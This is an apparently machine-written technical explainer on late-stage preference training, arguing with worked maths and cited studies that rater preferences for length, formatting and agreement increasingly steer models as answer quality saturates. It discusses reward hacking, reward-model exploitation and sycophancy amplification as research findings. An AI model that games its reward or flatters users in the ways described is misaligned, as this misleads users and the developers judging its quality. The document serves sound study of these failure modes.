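# Why Secondary Rater Preferences May Dominate Late-Stage Preference Training as Quality Saturates

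## How preference training works and what the hypothesis claims

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of the product or, very often now, another language model. Developers collect many of these choices and train the model to produce more answers like the ones raters pick. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

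While a model is weak, one of the two answers being compared may well be wrong, so the rater's choice carries information about correctness. As the model improves, more comparisons are between two good answers, and raters have to choose on other grounds. One hypothesis is that in the late rounds of preference training, length, formatting, familiarity and agreement with the user decide a growing share of comparisons, and that the model drifts toward raters' preferences on these traits.

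The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two answers to the question of how to sleep better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list for every day, a rule of thumb and a closing note about seeing a clinician. Both give sound advice. A rater could choose the long answer because it adds useful advice, such as getting morning light or getting up if you can't sleep, or because its headings look like effort. The rater could also choose the short one because the question needed only a sentence. A bare comparison records which answer the rater chose, but not why.

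### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers first use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate example answers. Preference training starts from the resulting checkpoint. Developers draw up a set of prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and ask raters to compare them. They use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts and ran the final optimisation on 31,000.

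Some interfaces offer raters a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary label before training, so "much better" and "barely better" count the same.

The next step turns the labels into scores. A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers commonly fit it under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

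P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data set.

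That single score combines everything that influenced the rater. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists factors including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface. The formula doesn't separate these factors, so if raters tend to prefer headings, headings raise the score on the same scale as correctness.

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation exploits its errors, so they add a KL penalty: a cost for moving away from a reference model, normally the checkpoint at which this stage began. Write π for the model in training, π_ref for the reference model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The objective is to maximise

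E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over answers that π produces, and KL is the average, over the same answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The strength β sets the price of movement, and a smaller β allows more of it.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof starts by combining the two terms of the objective, which are both averages over π's answers. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Apart from a constant, that average is the KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right-hand side above. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best π is that distribution.

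If β is small and training gets close to the optimum, a modest majority among raters can become a nearly invariable habit in the model. Suppose the reference model gives the plain answer and the one with headings equally often, and raters pick the one with headings 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5. Between these two answers, the optimal model with β = 1 also gives the one with headings 62% of the time. With β = 0.5 the figure is 73%, and with β = 0.1 the odds are e^5, or about 148 to 1. A real run stops after a limited number of steps and may never get close to the optimum.

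Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. Solving the closed-form optimum for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that depends only on how much the language model has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the reference, compared with the rejected one's. The language model thus serves as its own reward model, and a preference for headings in the labels trains it directly. In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, though it lowers the rejected one's more, and it is not clear where the lost probability goes. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several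 comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple.

### Where the compared answers come from

In offline training, the set of comparisons is fixed, and the answers may all come from other models. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, were trained on pairs with chosen answers from Qwen 3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. These pairs differ widely in quality by design, and the difference doesn't shrink as the trained model improves, so the hypothesis barely applies to them.

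Iterated training repeats a cycle, called a round, of sampling answers, collecting comparisons and training on them. Under a typical contract, a data vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. For this kind of training, developers prefer on-policy pairs, which are sampled from the model being trained or its latest checkpoint, although Lambert notes that people use the term more loosely for any model of the same family. If the model improves between rounds, both answers in the next comparison improve too.

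In online training, the model generates new answers as it changes, and a reward model scores them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a version in which a language model judges every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. Human choices affect this process only through whatever data the judge was trained on. The model being trained can therefore start producing answers unlike any that people compared, while the judge still chooses between them based on those earlier comparisons.

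### Preference training in 2026

Developers no longer rely mainly on preference training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. The model earns reward when a program confirms its answer or when the answer meets a written list of criteria. Some developers use checkable rewards alone. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes skipping RLHF because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training data, which avoided the need for a reward model and the noise it would add.

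General assistants still need preference training, since no program can check whether an explanation is clear. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports running both kinds of training together for the Super model, sending each answer to either a verifier or a reward model. It then trained several specialist "teachers", one of them mainly by RLHF for chat, and distilled them into a single model. Preference signals took a larger share near the end, with the chat teacher handling 20% of the prompts in the first distillation stage and 30% in the second. Accounting for batch sizes, that was a little over a quarter of the total. By the second stage, NVIDIA had dropped the agentic and reasoning teachers, and it aimed that stage partly at chat quality.

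Other recipes also put preference training last. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) places RLHF after training on verifiable rewards, and in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, the RLHF stage produces the released model. This order is common but not universal. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs before training on verifiable rewards. "Late-stage" in the hypothesis is therefore best read as late in a series of preference rounds, regardless of what training follows them.

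Once verifiers take over mathematics and code, the prompts left to raters are disproportionately ones where correctness would have decided few comparisons anyway. Secondary features could then decide a larger share of rater comparisons because the mix of prompts has changed, even if the model has not improved.

### Two kinds of preference and two kinds of saturation

A primary preference is a rater's preference for the answer that does better on what the comparison should measure, chiefly correctness and usefulness. A secondary preference is a preference for other features, such as length, formatting, tone, familiarity or agreement. Secondary preferences can be legitimate, since a numbered list may well help someone reading about sleep at two in the morning. Which preferences count as primary also depends on the task. In Lambert's comparison of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, taste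 is most of what a rater could be asked to judge.

The quality gap is the difference in correctness and usefulness between the two answers a rater compares. A near-tie is a pair whose gap is zero or too small for the rater to detect. Saturation means that most pairs are near-ties.

In true saturation the answers are equally good, so more expertise or checking time would not reveal a better one. Choosing one for its headings does not sacrifice correctness on that pair. In rater-limited saturation one answer is better, but the rater cannot tell which. This could easily happen with a pair Lambert uses to illustrate rankings. One answer only names Paris, while the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in the example prefers the longer answer, but a rater who does not check the date cannot know whether the additions made it better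 or worse.

Reward models have the same limitation. *Rufus-Air* left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of its RLHF stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. A verifier could have restored the primary signal on many of these prompts, but not where the answers were truly equal in quality. Without a verifier, training may favour the worse answer because it looks better.

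Near-ties do not by themselves show that a model has become good, either. Two answers with the same mistake are also tied.

### Four links

The hypothesis is a chain, and each of its four links can break while the others hold.

The hypothesis requires the quality gap between compared answers to shrink over rounds of training. This is plausible on a fixed set of prompts, since an improving model will more often get both answers right. But developers choose the prompts, and their choices could widen the gap again. For the chat teacher in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA looked for the model's weaknesses after each RLHF iteration and gathered data aimed at them. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it compared every answer with a fixed one from another model, Gemma 4 31B. Because the fixed answers don't improve, the gap widens once the trained model has surpassed them.

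The hypothesis requires raters to break near-ties using secondary preferences that they share. If each rater breaks ties at random or by a personal preference that others don't share, the choices largely cancel out and leave noise with no consistent direction. In a rival account, raters favour length or agreement with the user just as strongly when one answer is clearly better. The bias would then be in the labels from the first round, and saturation would only make it easier to notice.

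For the hypothesis to hold, the learned reward has to absorb these shared preferences, but it could also acquire them in other ways. In early comparisons, longer answers may have been better, and a reward model that learned "longer is better" from those pairs would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. The trained model would then drift just as the hypothesis predicts, even without near-ties in the data. A weak reward model could also cause such drift. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that more capable models increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, particularly a smaller or less capable one.

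Finally, the hypothesis requires optimisation to turn the learned preference into visible drift, such as longer answers or more flattery. In the closed-form optimum, a large β prevents this by keeping the model near its reference, and a style that the reference never produces stays at zero probability however well it would score. Developers sometimes counter drift directly, as with the length penalty in *Rufus-Air*. Drift can also come from supervised fine-tuning instead of comparisons. NVIDIA refreshed the chat examples for that stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super's training with answers from newer Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. A model can pick up headings and a manner of speaking by imitating such answers, before any rater has compared two of its own.

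## What a shrinking quality gap does to labels and to training

A small model of the rater turns the hypothesis into something one can calculate. Suppose the rater attaches a utility to each answer:

utility = q + s + noise

Here q is the answer's quality and s is the value the rater puts on its secondary features, or style for short. The noise covers lapses of attention, moods and slips. The rater picks the answer with the higher utility, so apart from the noise, the choice depends only on the quality gap Δq and the style gap Δs, both measured as answer A minus answer B.

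Because the terms add, a given style advantage counts the same whether the quality gap is wide or narrow. This assumes that a rater's tastes never change, which is a useful starting point because any drift that appears under this assumption cannot come from raters caring more about style as models improve.

### How often style reverses the choice

We ignore noise for now and assume that, across pairs, Δq and Δs follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations σq and σs. Style overrides quality when Δq + Δs has the opposite sign from Δq, and the override share is the fraction of pairs in which this happens.

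Geometry gives the answer. Divide each gap by its standard deviation and plot every pair as a point, with the scaled quality gap x on the horizontal axis and the scaled style gap y on the vertical one. The cloud of points looks the same in every direction from the centre, so the fraction inside any wedge is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. Quality alone would favour A at every point to the right of the vertical axis. The rater in fact favours A at every point to the right of a tilted line, σq·x + σs·y = 0, which makes an angle of arctan(σs/σq) with that axis. The choices differ in the two wedges between the axis and the line, so

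override share = 2 · arctan(σs/σq) / 2π = arctan(σs/σq) / π

With σs fixed at 1, the override share is about 10% when σq = 3, 25% when σq = 1, and 41% when σq = 0.3. It can never exceed 50%, because a rater who judged only style would still pick the better answer half the time by chance.

As overrides become more common, the average quality lost per override falls, from 0.60 units when σq is 3 to 0.47 when it is 1 and 0.21 when it is 0.3. Averaged over all comparisons, the loss is 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09 at those same values, so it peaks partway through saturation and then falls.

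That is true saturation. In rater-limited saturation, the real quality gaps stay wide. Suppose they keep a standard deviation of 3 but the rater notices only a tenth of each gap. The rater then behaves as if σq were 0.3, so style overrides quality in the same 41% of comparisons and the labels look identical to those from true saturation. However, each override now loses about 2.1 units of quality.

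If we add the noise back and assume it follows a logistic distribution, we get the Bradley-Terry model. The chance of preferring A is then σ(Δq + Δs), where σ without a subscript is the logistic function. When two answers are tied in quality, a style advantage of 0.4 raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. When the answer is already ahead by 2 in quality, the same advantage raises its chance only from 88% to 92%.

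Style adds 0.4 to the log-odds in both cases, but it changes the probability less at the wide gap because quality already mostly decides the choice. So a finding that longer answers gain most when two answers are close in quality does not show that raters give length more weight in those cases. To show that, a researcher would have to find that length has a larger effect on the log-odds when the answers are close.

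### A larger share is not a larger weight

If the formula describes the raters correctly, training a reward model on near-ties does not make it give style more weight. Suppose the reward model fits r = a·q + b·s. The training loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which happens at a = b = 1 for any mix of pairs, provided that both gaps vary and are not proportional to each other. Cutting σq from 3 to 0.3 quadruples the override share but leaves b at 1.

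Near-ties make the quality weight, a, harder to estimate. With σq = 0.3, the standard error on a is at least 0.21 for a fit to 1,000 comparisons and at least 0.07 for a fit to 10,000. The estimate can be too high or too low, so this error does not systematically bias the result toward style, but a training method that shrinks poorly measured weights toward zero could create such a bias.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a related result about answers to a user who holds a false belief. They pair each answer that agrees with the user with each answer that corrects the user, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher mean score exactly when these average log-odds are positive. Counting the pairings in which raters usually prefer the agreeing answer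 is not enough to determine this, because the strength of each preference also matters.

Suppose that in nine of ten pairings, raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 55% of the time, and in the tenth, where the error is glaring, only 5% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are about −0.11, so the reward still favours correction. If the error in the tenth pairing becomes too subtle to notice, and raters choose agreement 55% of the time there too, the average rises to +0.20 and the reward favours agreement. This happens because raters no longer see the quality difference that outweighed their preference for agreement, even though that preference is no stronger than before.

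The result holds even if the reward model's fit is moderately bad. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, Shapira and colleagues' bound still guarantees a higher score for agreement once the average log-odds exceed 0.22, equivalent to a preference of about 55.5%.

Rater-limited saturation does change the weights. If a rater notices only a tenth of the real quality gap, their labels fit r = 0.1·q + s, where q is real quality and s is style. Style then counts ten times as much relative to real quality as it would if the rater noticed the whole gap.

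### The room left for improvement

With constant weights, saturation has to act through what training can still change. Let g be any feature of an answer that one can put a number on, such as its word count, or a 1 for headings and a 0 for none. Under the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the average of g is E_ref[g · exp(r/β)] / Z, where E_ref averages over answers from the reference model and Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Subtracting the reference model's own average leaves a covariance:

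E_opt[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Shapira and colleagues state this identity with β as the inverse of the penalty used here. When r/β varies little between answers, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, apart from a constant factor that cancels, and to first order

shift in g ≈ Cov_ref(g, r) / β

Training can change a feature of the model's answers only to the extent that the feature already varies among those answers and correlates with the reward.

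If r = q + s in the formula, with q and s independent, quality's covariance with the reward is the variance of q, and style's is the variance of s. The gap between two independent answers has twice the variance of a single answer, so σq = 3 means a variance of 4.5 per answer, and σs = 1 means 0.5. Training then shifts average quality by 4.5/β and average style by 0.5/β, a ratio of 9:1. When σq falls to 0.3, quality shifts by 0.045/β and style still shifts by 0.5/β, a ratio of 0.09:1. These figures are exact for normal distributions at any β.

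Once quality saturates, style keeps changing at the same rate but quality stops improving, so a model that was getting better and wordier now only gets wordier. A developer who tracked only length would see no change of pace at that point. In the rater-limited case, answers still vary in real quality, but the reward picks up only a tenth of that variance. Real quality therefore improves by 0.45/β, a tenth of what careful raters would have achieved from the same answers.

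Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the shift by sampling N answers to each prompt and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. As N grew, the rate of agreement rose where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell where their average was lower. They also warn that the average score can be a poor guide to the direction under strong optimisation, because a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can reverse it.

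Low reward variance also limits training that stops short of the closed-form optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the rewards of a model's answers vary little, the objective is nearly flat, and both the learned reward and the true one rise slowly. This suggests that a model whose quality has saturated should change little unless differences in style make the rewards vary.

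Some widely used methods rescale the reward, however, which can speed up the drift. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and in its standard form divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) works through the case where rewards are simply right or wrong. If half the group is right, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1. If 90% are right, each correct answer gets +0.33. At 99%, each correct answer gets +0.10 and each wrong answer gets about −10. If every answer is right, correctness provides no training signal.

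If the reward includes a small style term, that term becomes the only difference within such a group, and the division magnifies it. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generators and calls it "illusory advantage". Near-identical scores produce large updates, and the model over-optimises for trivial or spurious differences. In the running example, the standard deviation of the reward falls from 2.24 to 0.74 as quality saturates, so dividing by it triples the shift in style for the same β. With this kind of normalisation, saturation makes style drift faster in absolute terms as well.

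Training can also favour style over quality before quality saturates. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for the required format. Without regularisation, the model concentrated on the format and reached 52% accuracy. Accuracy still had plenty of room to improve, but the format was easier to learn. A penalty on large gradients raised accuracy to 56%, with slightly worse formatting.

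### Adding up over rounds

The KL penalty constrains the model less if developers reset the penalty's reference to the latest model at the start of each round. Suppose training reaches the optimum every time. After round one, π₁ is proportional to π₀ · exp(r₁/β). Round two starts from π₁, so π₂ is proportional to π₁ · exp(r₂/β), which equals π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β). After t rounds, the exponent is the sum of the t rewards divided by β. A preference present in every round's reward grows in proportion to t, whereas independent random errors grow only with the square root of t.

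With an unchanging reward, the exponent is t·r/β, the same as in a single run with the penalty cut to β/t. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive this path in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They prove that, with a fixed reference, a basic policy-gradient method can push the probability of the best answers to near zero while the average reward rises, and can then need exponentially many steps to recover. Resetting the reference avoids this because each round can make only a small change and the improvements still accumulate. They list ProRL and DeepSeek's method among those that use resets, and show that the algorithms behind the Kimi models implicitly have a similar effect.

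Small unwanted tilts accumulate in the same way. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) attributes reward hacking in image generators to this accumulation, under the same idealised assumptions of a fixed reward and an exact optimum in each round. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) points out that the tilts also shape the data, because later rounds draw their answers from a model already tilted toward high rewards.

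The table shows a made-up example in which half the answers are correct at the start and, independently, half have headings. A correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, headings add 0.5, β is 1, and the reference model resets each round.

| Rounds completed | Correct answers | Answers with headings | Pairs that differ in correctness | Pairs that differ in headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
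| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 92% | 0.01% | 14% |

The share of correct responses rises by 38 points in the first round, 10 in the second and fewer than 2 in the third. The share with headings rises by 12, 11 and 9 points, so from the second round on it changes more than correctness does. The raters' preferences and the reward weights stay the same throughout. If the reference had stayed fixed, the model would have ended every round at 88% correct and 62% with headings.

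In theory, a weaker penalty (a smaller β) should have matched the resets, but no value of β did when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. For a one-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. They attribute the gain to training long enough between resets for the model to settle where small changes matter less and the learned reward is more accurate.

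So accumulated tilts can improve results as scored by the gold model. The experiment cannot show whether style drifted, because any stylistic preference in the gold model's scores counted as quality. But resets made little difference to DPO, and on a set of general instructions they beat an ordinary KL penalty at only one of three model sizes. Some recent recipes for rule-based rewards drop the KL penalty, which leaves the length of training and the optimiser's settings to limit the tilt.

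### When the argument fails

These results all depend on style continuing to vary after quality stops varying. But as a model improves, its samples may also become more alike in layout and tone. If σs fell to 0.1 while σq fell from 3 to 0.3, the override share in the noise-free model would stay at 10%, and quality would still move nine times as far as style. With logistic noise, chance would decide most labels, since a style gap of 0.1 at a tie in quality gives the better-styled answer only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. How fast the two gaps shrink in real training has to be measured.

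Raters must also favor the same style, because even partial disagreement weakens the learned preference. If three quarters of them would give headings a style advantage of +0.4 and the rest −0.4, raters as a group would prefer the response with headings 55% of the time when quality is tied. That corresponds to a style advantage of about 0.2 instead of 0.4.

Finally, this effect requires that ties be turned into choices, as they are when an interface has no tie option. If raters could mark pairs as ties and developers left those pairs out of training, style would decide far fewer labels.

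### What people do when options are close

In the additive model, raters trade style against quality at a constant rate. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a different rule, the lexicographic semiorder. A person using it compares two options on the most important dimension and chooses by that alone if the difference exceeds a threshold ε. Otherwise, the person chooses by the next most important dimension. In Tversky's example, an employer wants the brighter applicant but does not trust small differences in test scores, so if two candidates are within three IQ points, the employer hires the more experienced one. The rule makes most sense when the main dimension is hard to measure, as correctness often is for a rater.

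With ε = 1 and no noise, the semiorder gives override shares of 13%, 34% and 50% at σq = 3, 1 and 0.3. The additive model gave 10%, 25% and 41%, so a rising override share would barely help distinguish the two models. They differ sharply when the quality gap is wide. At a gap of 2, a style advantage of 0.4 raises the win chance from 88% to 92% under the additive model with noise, but has no effect under the semiorder. The semiorder also strengthens the hypothesis, because a Bradley-Terry fit would then be misspecified and would give style more weight as more pairs fell within the threshold.

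To look for the rule, Tversky offered students gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. The students had to choose one gamble each time, and they saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Of 18 students, Tversky selected the eight who seemed to follow the rule and tested them over five weeks. Six chose by the prize when the chances were close and by the chances when those were far apart, so their preferences formed a circle. In a separate group of 36, 13 showed this pattern with the original gambles, six when Tversky doubled the differences in the chances, and eight when he shrank the differences in the prizes. Both drops fit the hypothesis that secondary features matter less when the primary gap is wider or when the secondary features themselves vary less.

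Tversky selected participants who showed the pattern, so his main experiment shows that some people use such a rule but not how many. Later work casts doubt on even that limited finding. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and concludes that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) ran four new studies in which most people combined attributes, and very few showed the circular preferences that a variant of the semiorder predicts. A strict threshold is therefore a poor default assumption about raters, though they may still discount small quality gaps without ignoring them.

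If some raters do behave this way, the usual kind of reward model cannot represent their preferences, because it gives each answer a single score and so always puts answers in a consistent order. In Tversky's example, a car buyer starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, each for a price that seems negligible. The final bill is $2,593, and the buyer would now rather have the basic car. Similarly, raters who only compare answers from the latest checkpoint could accept a small loss of quality in every round and end with a model they would reject if they saw its answers beside those from the first round. Developers could check for this by including some old answers in the comparisons.

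Experiments by Paul Slovic found, however, that people choose consistently between some equally valued options. In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974; journal version 1975), people first adjusted two options until they valued them equally. One option was better on the more important dimension, and the other made up for it on the less important one. Later the same people chose between the two. Most theories of choice implied that they would choose roughly at random. In an experiment with 101 students and ten kinds of option, 78% of the choices went to the option that was better on the dimension the student considered more important. The figure ranged from 64% for athletes, described by their chin-ups and sit-ups, to 88% for gifts of cash and coupons. A week later, about 80% of the students chose the same way again.

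The students might have matched the options badly, so Slovic also ran a version that needed no matching. He asked eleven people to choose between two typists, one faster and one neater, and told them to assume that the advantages cancelled exactly. Ten chose the neater typist. Slovic's explanation is that people settle hard choices in a way they can easily justify to themselves and others.

Suppose a rater values two answers equally overall, but one is slightly but visibly more accurate and the other is better presented. The additive model predicts an even split. The semiorder predicts that the rater will choose the better-presented answer if the difference in accuracy is below the threshold. Slovic's result predicts that the rater will choose the more accurate answer because that choice is easier to defend. This would hold back the drift toward style as long as raters can see any difference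 in accuracy.

Once raters can see no difference in quality, the more important dimension no longer favours either answer, and Slovic's experiments did not cover that case. If raters still need a defensible reason, they will look for the next best justification rather than choose at random. "It was more thorough" is easier to defend than "I like bullet points", so length that passes for thoroughness should decide more near-ties than formatting that is a matter of taste.

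## How sampling from the current model narrows what a comparison can measure

Developers prefer on-policy pairs because a reward model has to be accurate on the answers that the current model writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a reward model that learned only from pairs sampled from the model about to be trained ranked that model's answers correctly 66% of the time, compared with 59% for one that learned only from a general collection of answers.

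Sampling both answers in a pair from the same weights limits what a comparison can measure. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities, so two samples differ by chance while what the model has learned stays the same. If it learned the wrong date for an event, both answers will probably give the wrong date. But there are many acceptable ways to open an answer or lay it out, so one answer can easily be a list and the other a paragraph.

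Let p be the chance that a sampled answer to a given prompt is correct. Two independent samples differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over prompts, with a mean accuracy of m, this gives

share of pairs that differ in correctness = 2m(1 − m) − 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it had an 80% chance on every prompt, 32% of pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer. Now suppose it always gets 70% of prompts right, always gets 10% wrong and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its accuracy is still 80%, but only 10% of pairs differ in correctness. Both answers are right in 75% of pairs and both are wrong in 15%. One correct answer may still be more useful than another, but correctness can no longer decide between them.

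For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had raters choose one of two answers and then grade the difference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. The share of near-ties, the pairs given the lowest grade, rose sharply over the weekly batches as the model improved. This happened even though Meta took the two answers from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The lowest grade could reflect either true or rater-limited saturation.

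### What still varies between two answers

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding how the answers in a data set differ without deciding in advance what to look for. They distinguish measurable preferences, which are features that vary between the two answers, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which answer people chose. If both answers to every prompt are formal, we cannot learn from the data whether people like informality.

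Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does. A language model reads pairs with high values and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't match the values. The raters' choices are used only in the last step, a logistic regression that estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length between the answers.

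For two of the seven data sets analysed, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the models' answers were collected differently. The PRISM project sampled answers independently from 21 language models at high temperature. Its pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, Meta prompted a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values. These had a fairly consistent style but differed in substance, for instance in whether they suggested practical steps or a change of mindset.

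In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to reflect different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. People's choices varied widely, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. On average, four samples from one model included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four diverse answers together raised this to 60%. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because answers can differ in wording and still express the same values.

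Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of sample. The rater was a language model that always favoured one value, such as tradition. After fine-tuning on independently sampled answers, models beat their original versions in about half of comparisons, no better than chance. After fine-tuning on the deliberately diverse answers, they won about 70–90%. The rater's preference was the same throughout, so the difference came from how well the samples let the rater express it.

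Movva and colleagues also measured which features people preferred when the answers differed in them. On Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raised an answer's win rate by 19 points at equal length. If the effect is symmetric, the formatted answer wins about 60% of the time, which corresponds to a style advantage of nearly 0.4 in the additive model. Raters in Community Alignment favoured structure even more strongly, and using prose instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. However, an estimated 18% of them preferred prose, and no other feature divided raters as much.

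The strongest effect on Arena was a 31-point drop for refusing the user's request. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the other answer often contained unsafe content. Refusing and complying produce very different responses, so this preference could affect the labels even without near-ties. The preference also affected reward models. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such pairs, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss on other tests.

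The Markdown result is harder to interpret because Arena pairs come from different models, and the better model may also use more headings. The regression adjusts for length but not for quality, and Movva and colleagues describe their results as correlations. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. Their analysis therefore covers the prompts where secondary features can most affect which response raters prefer, but it cannot show whether those features gain influence as a model improves.

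### Stalling or drifting

In the additive model, drift depends on style continuing to vary after quality stops varying. If two samples become alike in every respect, learning should stall instead.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed answers converging under self-rewarding, a method in which a model samples several answers to each prompt, scores them itself and trains by DPO on the best and worst. Over four iterations with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, as scored by a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini. The answers' last-layer representations also became more similar. The scoring scale stops at five points, which may exaggerate the convergence, since the gap must narrow once even the rejected answers score well.

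Wang and colleagues trace the consequence through the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each training update:

gradient = −β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

Here r̂ measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer than the reference model does, multiplied by β. The factor containing it always lies between 0 and 1. The last factor sets the direction, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. If h is an answer's internal representation, their theorem states that

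‖∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)‖ ≤ C · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The proof treats the gradient as a smooth function of h. Such a function can change between two points by at most C times the distance between them, where C is its steepest slope along the line joining them. Two paraphrases have almost the same h, so the push toward one nearly cancels the push away from the other. This is an idealisation, because text is discrete and C can differ from pair to pair.

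The quality gap does not appear in this gradient, because DPO uses only which answer won. An answer in prose and an equally good one with headings can have quite different representations. If the judge keeps choosing headings, the updates add up and the model drifts toward them. The theorem therefore predicts a stall only if the answers also converge in style. Learning could also stall if the judge's choices are too inconsistent for the updates to add up.

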